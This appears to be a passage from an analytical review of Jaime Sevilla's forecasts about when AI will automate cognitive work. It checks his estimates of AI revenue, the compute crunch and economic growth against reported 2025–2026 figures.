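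| October 2024 | AI that can take over scientific and technological progress | 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP, no date |
| January 2025 | Full automation of work | No date |
| September 2025 | AI that can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person | Most likely 2034, with a median perhaps ten years later |
| September 2025 | AI and robots that can replace practically all human labor | About 2040, in the same modal scenario |

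A difference between one row and the next doesn't necessarily mean Sevilla changed his mind. AI could take over most scientific work while still failing at some ordinary office tasks, and it could do every office task long before there were enough robots to replace builders or nurses.

The range of staff predictions in Henshall's 2024 profile is a small clue to Sevilla's own prediction. The earliest date was a decade away, so if Sevilla was including himself, his date for the first milestone was 2034 or later.

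That October, he told Filan that 10^26 FLOP was probably too little for AI that could take over science, because developers had almost reached that amount and such AI did not seem close. He thought 10^40 was too much, because the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated that rerunning the evolution of the human species would take roughly that much computation, and he thought current methods could probably do better than evolution. He said his probability might be spread about evenly between 10^26 and 10^36, with each tenfold increase equally likely.

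An earlier Epoch AI method, the Direct Approach, estimated that it would take 10^30 to 3x10^35 FLOP to train a model whose scientific papers nobody could distinguish from a person's. Sevilla treated this as an upper bound because writing something useful is easier than imitating a person perfectly.

Sevilla's compute range implies a rough forecast, though he never worked it out in the interview. He expected the largest training run to reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would cover three of the range's ten tenfold steps and so give a 30% chance of such AI by then. He seemed to expect developers to cover the rest of the range between 2030 and 2050. At a steady pace, they would pass its halfway point, 10^31 FLOP, around 2036. The forecast depends on a range that he offered very tentatively.

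In the January 2025 podcast, Sevilla asked whether there would be full automation by the end of the decade. Besiroglu thought that was probably too soon. Erdil said some people at Epoch AI thought AI might do remote jobs as cheaply as a person within 10 or 15 years, but he expected it to take longer, partly because AI needs far more examples than people do to learn something new. That makes it a poor replacement for an employee who picks up the job in a few months. Sevilla gave no date of his own, but he said AI would replace people in remote work first and in physical work later.

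By September he was suggesting 2034 as a possible date. He expected the 10^29 FLOP model of 2030 to be very impressive but to leave a "long tail" of cognitive tasks undone, such as fine motor control, keeping track of a strategic situation and staying coherent while pursuing a goal. He guessed that these would take less than another 10,000-fold increase in compute, "maybe half of that". He meant half on a logarithmic scale, which is a hundredfold increase, and he thought developers might achieve it by 2034.

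A hundred times 10^29 FLOP is 10^31, the middle of the range he had given Filan. The milestones differ, so this could be a coincidence, but his idea of how much compute very general AI needs seems to have changed little in those eleven months.

Sevilla's argument for the date is weaker. He expected construction of data centers and power plants to slow down after 2030, but a hundredfold increase between 2030 and 2034 requires growth of about 3.2x a year, slightly faster than the 2.9x a year needed to get from Grok 4 to 10^29. If growth fell to 2x a year after 2030, the hundredfold increase would take until late 2036 or 2037. His assumptions therefore imply a date a few years after 2034, unless better methods make up the difference.

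Edelman's date was 2035, and she and Sevilla remarked that they were pretty much in agreement. They agreed only on the most likely date, and differed mostly over how badly progress might stall. Her 90% confidence interval ran from 2027 to 2045 or 2050, which leaves at most a 10% chance of a later arrival. If Sevilla's median for the same milestone is around 2044, he gives a later arrival nearly even odds.

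AI can't yet do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, so the forecast has not resolved. Progress since the forecast has been fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That score was above the earlier trend for models that reason step by step.

Sevilla's prediction about mathematics came true years early and with a small fraction of the compute he had in mind, but that doesn't justify moving his 2034 date earlier by the same amount. Developers can check a proof or a program automatically and train on whatever passes, but they have no comparable check for whether an AI has kept track of a company's strategy for six months. The 2034 date depends on the tasks on which AI improves most slowly, and faster progress elsewhere is weak evidence of when AI will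 be able to do them.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Several of them moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Sevilla is not among these researchers, and his target of "every" task is harder to reach than "most" cognitive work. He is not known to have revised his dates in 2026, so his latest ones are 15 months old and predate both GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

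## Predictions about AI revenue, demand and economic growth

In the September 2025 podcast, Sevilla appears to be the speaker who said that AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year and tripling their revenue every year. He thought tripling would be very hard to keep up, but that it was "not crazy" for revenue to double every year until 2030. In the scenario he considered most likely, AI companies would earn several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030.

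These two statements are some way apart. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $30.4 billion in December 2025. Doubling every year would raise that to about $970 billion by December 2030, while $300 billion needs growth of only about 1.6x a year:

| December | Doubling every year | 1.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 2026 | $61 billion | $48 billion |
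| 2027 | $122 billion | $76 billion |
| 2028 | $243 billion | $120 billion |
| 2030 | $973 billion | $300 billion |

Actual revenue is far ahead of both paths. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a securities filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report with anonymous sources. Their combined $131 billion excludes xAI but already exceeds the doubling path's figure for December 2027. Reaching $300 billion by the end of 2030 would now take growth of only about 22% a year.

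The total is a little high. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Annualized revenue also exceeds what a growing company has actually earned. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Using that figure lowers the total to $118 billion, still nearly twice the doubling path's value for December 2026.

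Revenue growth has recently slowed. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. But growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7x a year, and doubling in a year requires only 19% a quarter. OpenAI is doing worse. Its annualized revenue was flat for two months and ended November about 20% below its own target. Even so, the two companies' combined annualized revenue had grown from $105 billion in August to $131 billion, or about 25% in roughly three months.

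According to You and Bye, one possible reason growth sped up in 2026 is that AI coding tools became good enough around the end of 2025 to attract a wave of new spending. OpenAI's revenue surged similarly after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, growing more than tenfold in 2023 before only tripling in 2024. If the coding boom fades in the same way, growth could fall back to the doubling Sevilla had in mind, but starting from much higher revenue.

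Respondents to the AI Digest survey also underestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion for the end of 2025. Epoch AI considered whether they had confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year, but of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant full-year revenue.

The survey's outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The median forecast was 3.4 times that figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extended earlier growth of 2x to 3x a year, but revenue grew about 4.8x. Sevilla had more recent figures and still assumed that growth would slow, as it usually does at large companies, but it has not slowed at these two so far.

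### Digital workers and profits

In October 2025, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to deploy millions of digital workers, perhaps tens of millions, but only on a narrow range of tasks. Digital workers are AI systems doing work that a person would otherwise do.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* later estimated that the memory chipmakers ship worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If the frontier agents worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours a week. The narrow range of tasks that agents can do is still a serious limit. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that none of the six models it tried on its own work in November 2026 met the standard it expects of employees.

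In January 2026, Sevilla and others examined whether AI companies could become profitable, using GPT-5 as their main example. They estimated that GPT-5 brought in more than it cost to run, but that a newer model replaced it before the difference covered what OpenAI had spent developing it. A company in that position can still become profitable if its revenue grows faster than its development costs.

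Anthropic has since managed it, though only briefly. Nolan reports that it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost about $5 billion according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

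OpenAI is much further from a profit. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic's future profits depend on continued revenue growth. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which is more than its current annualized revenue. If its revenue stopped growing, it could not pay for what it has ordered.

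### The compute crunch

In May 2026, Sevilla and his colleague Luke Emberson warned that demand for AI might soon exceed the computing power available to run it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want.

To estimate supply, Emberson and Sevilla assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were running one large open model, Kimi K2.6. A model first processes the whole request, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips can calculate. It then generates its answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips can move data out of memory. Emberson and Sevilla calculated the time for both stages, then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs.

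The chips could produce 20 billion tokens of output a second if each request were 8,000 tokens long, but only 6 billion at 25,000 tokens and 500 million at 128,000. Long requests are common when AI agents write software.

To estimate demand, they assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as people at Apple or Meta, which gave a total of between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. They estimated that demand was growing about 10x a year and supply 3.4x. The growth rate for demand came from Google's token counts and an outside estimate for all providers, neither of which shows how large the models were. Falling prices had also encouraged people to use more.

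At those rates, demand would grow almost three times as fast as supply each year. For requests of 25,000 tokens, the high estimate of demand would pass supply in about five months, but the low estimate would take about three years. For the longest requests, the high estimate was already eight times supply. Emberson and Sevilla thought a crunch was probably near. They predicted that tokens from large models would become more expensive and that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones.

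Some signs of a shortage were already visible. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic had made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI had begun to close its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding tool surged.

The evidence since May is mixed. Anthropic says in its filing that computing power under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its long-term deals, as one would expect in a shortage. But the leading developers have cut their prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI cut prices on two of its latest models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Some customers did switch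 to cheaper models, but competition seems to have mattered more than scarcity.

Supply may also have grown faster than Emberson and Sevilla assumed. Epoch AI found in November that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, although total computing power had grown only 2.6x. If demand is still growing 10x a year, the extra supply delays the crunch but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI's flat revenue is a reason to doubt that demand is growing that fast, at least among paying customers. Landymore reports that insiders attribute the flat revenue to customers not increasing their spending, and doesn't mention a lack of chips.

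### From 2% growth to 4%, and then 10%

Sevilla expected AI to raise US economic growth from about 2% a year to 4% by the end of the decade. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so two extra percentage points of growth would add about $600 billion. If AI revenue doubled from $485 billion to $970 billion in 2030, the increase would account for most of that, provided that all the customers were American and none of them cut other spending to pay for it. On the slower path to $300 billion, revenue would rise by only $110 billion that year, and most of the extra growth would have to come from investment or from benefits that users don't pay for.

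Edelman thought that spending on chips and data centers might raise measured growth before the use of AI did. Some evidence supports this. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. That implies total growth of about 2.5%, not much above normal. AI investment may have partly replaced other investment, so its large contribution doesn't prove that it made the economy grow much faster.

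Sevilla expected economic growth of 10% a year and AI revenue in the trillions by about 2035, when AI does all cognitive tasks in the most likely scenario. He sometimes compared the 10% with US growth and sometimes applied it to the whole world, where it would be harder to achieve.

Sevilla used the rule of thumb that AI has to take over about 1% of people's tasks in a given year to add one percentage point to economic growth that year. In simple terms, people then have about 1% more time for other work, so the economy can produce about 1% more. This gain happens only once, so AI has to take over another 1% the next year to keep growth at the higher rate. By this rule, growth of 4% requires AI to take over 2% of tasks a year, and growth of 10% requires 8%.

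Sevilla also cited an Epoch AI estimate that about 30% of working time in the US goes to tasks that people can do remotely, so AI could do them without robots. At 8% a year, AI would automate all of these tasks in less than four years. If it took a decade, automating them would add only three percentage points to growth each year, for total growth of about 5%. Sevilla said that automating them over a decade could "maybe" bring growth up to 10%, which is twice what his rule implies. Elsewhere in the conversation, he spoke of 10% growth for a few years, which fits the rule better.

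Edelman was less sure of the rule. She thought AI could already do between 0.1% and 10% of economically useful tasks, and that it might have to take over a much larger share before growth changed noticeably.

### Why the forecast is lower than GATE's

Epoch AI's GATE model, which Sevilla and eight co-authors published in March 2025, generally predicts much faster growth. In the podcast, one speaker defined explosive growth as at least 30% a year and said Epoch AI's models often predicted much more than that once AI could do every job.

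The main difference is how investors behave. In GATE, they weigh the probabilities and invest according to what AI could eventually be worth, so they will spend enormous sums early. A speaker who appears to be Edelman called this her biggest disagreement with the model. She thought real investors don't know whether the right amount to invest is billions or trillions, so they look at current revenue and plan only a year or two ahead. Sevilla seems to have agreed that this difference was why their economic modelling had been "so aggressive".

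He summarized her alternative as "Yafah Math". In this model, investors spend about ten times AI's current revenue each year, and each tenfold expansion of infrastructure takes a year longer than the one before. The first three expansions would take six years in total, and the fourth another four.

The first part of the rule has held up fairly well. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, seven or eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only about five times the revenue of the whole generative AI market, which You and Bye put at nearly $200 billion. By either comparison, spending is well above revenue but roughly in proportion to it.

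### Too fast or too slow

Sevilla expected economists to call the 10% forecast insanely high and AI researchers to call it insanely low.

Economists can point out that US growth has stayed near 2% for about 70 years, even as computers and the internet spread. They can also question the 1% rule. If AI cuts the time a task takes by only a quarter, using it for 1% of tasks adds a quarter of a point to growth, not a full point. As AI makes some work cheap, the slow and expensive work that remains holds back the rest of the economy.

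Sevilla accepted part of the last argument, since he thought growth much above 10% would need robots. He and Edelman expected few delays in adoption, because people already had ChatGPT on their phones and AI could help them fit it into their work. The growth in revenue since then supports their view, but revenue of $131 billion is still less than half a percent of US output. If the decade Sevilla added to get his median also applies to growth, he gives about even odds that 10% growth will come after 2045. Erdil's median for growth of just 5% is even later.

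Edelman gave many of the arguments that 10% was too low. She argued that once AI can do scientific work, the number of researchers could rise a thousandfold, and they could run huge numbers of experiments at once. She suggested some fields might advance by a decade in a single year, but lowered her average to about three years when Sevilla objected. AI could also guide unskilled workers through skilled manual jobs, which would make it easier to build robots.

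Sevilla admitted that he had no rigorous argument against this. He noted that doubling the number of human researchers brings only modest gains, and that experiments can only be designed so cleverly. He guessed that if everyone were as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, the world might move twice as fast, not a hundred times as fast. He thought that guiding unskilled workers might raise robot production by 50%, but factories would still need more machines. Edelman thought developers had yet to reach a price of $100,000 per robot. At that price, 100 million robots would cost $10 trillion.
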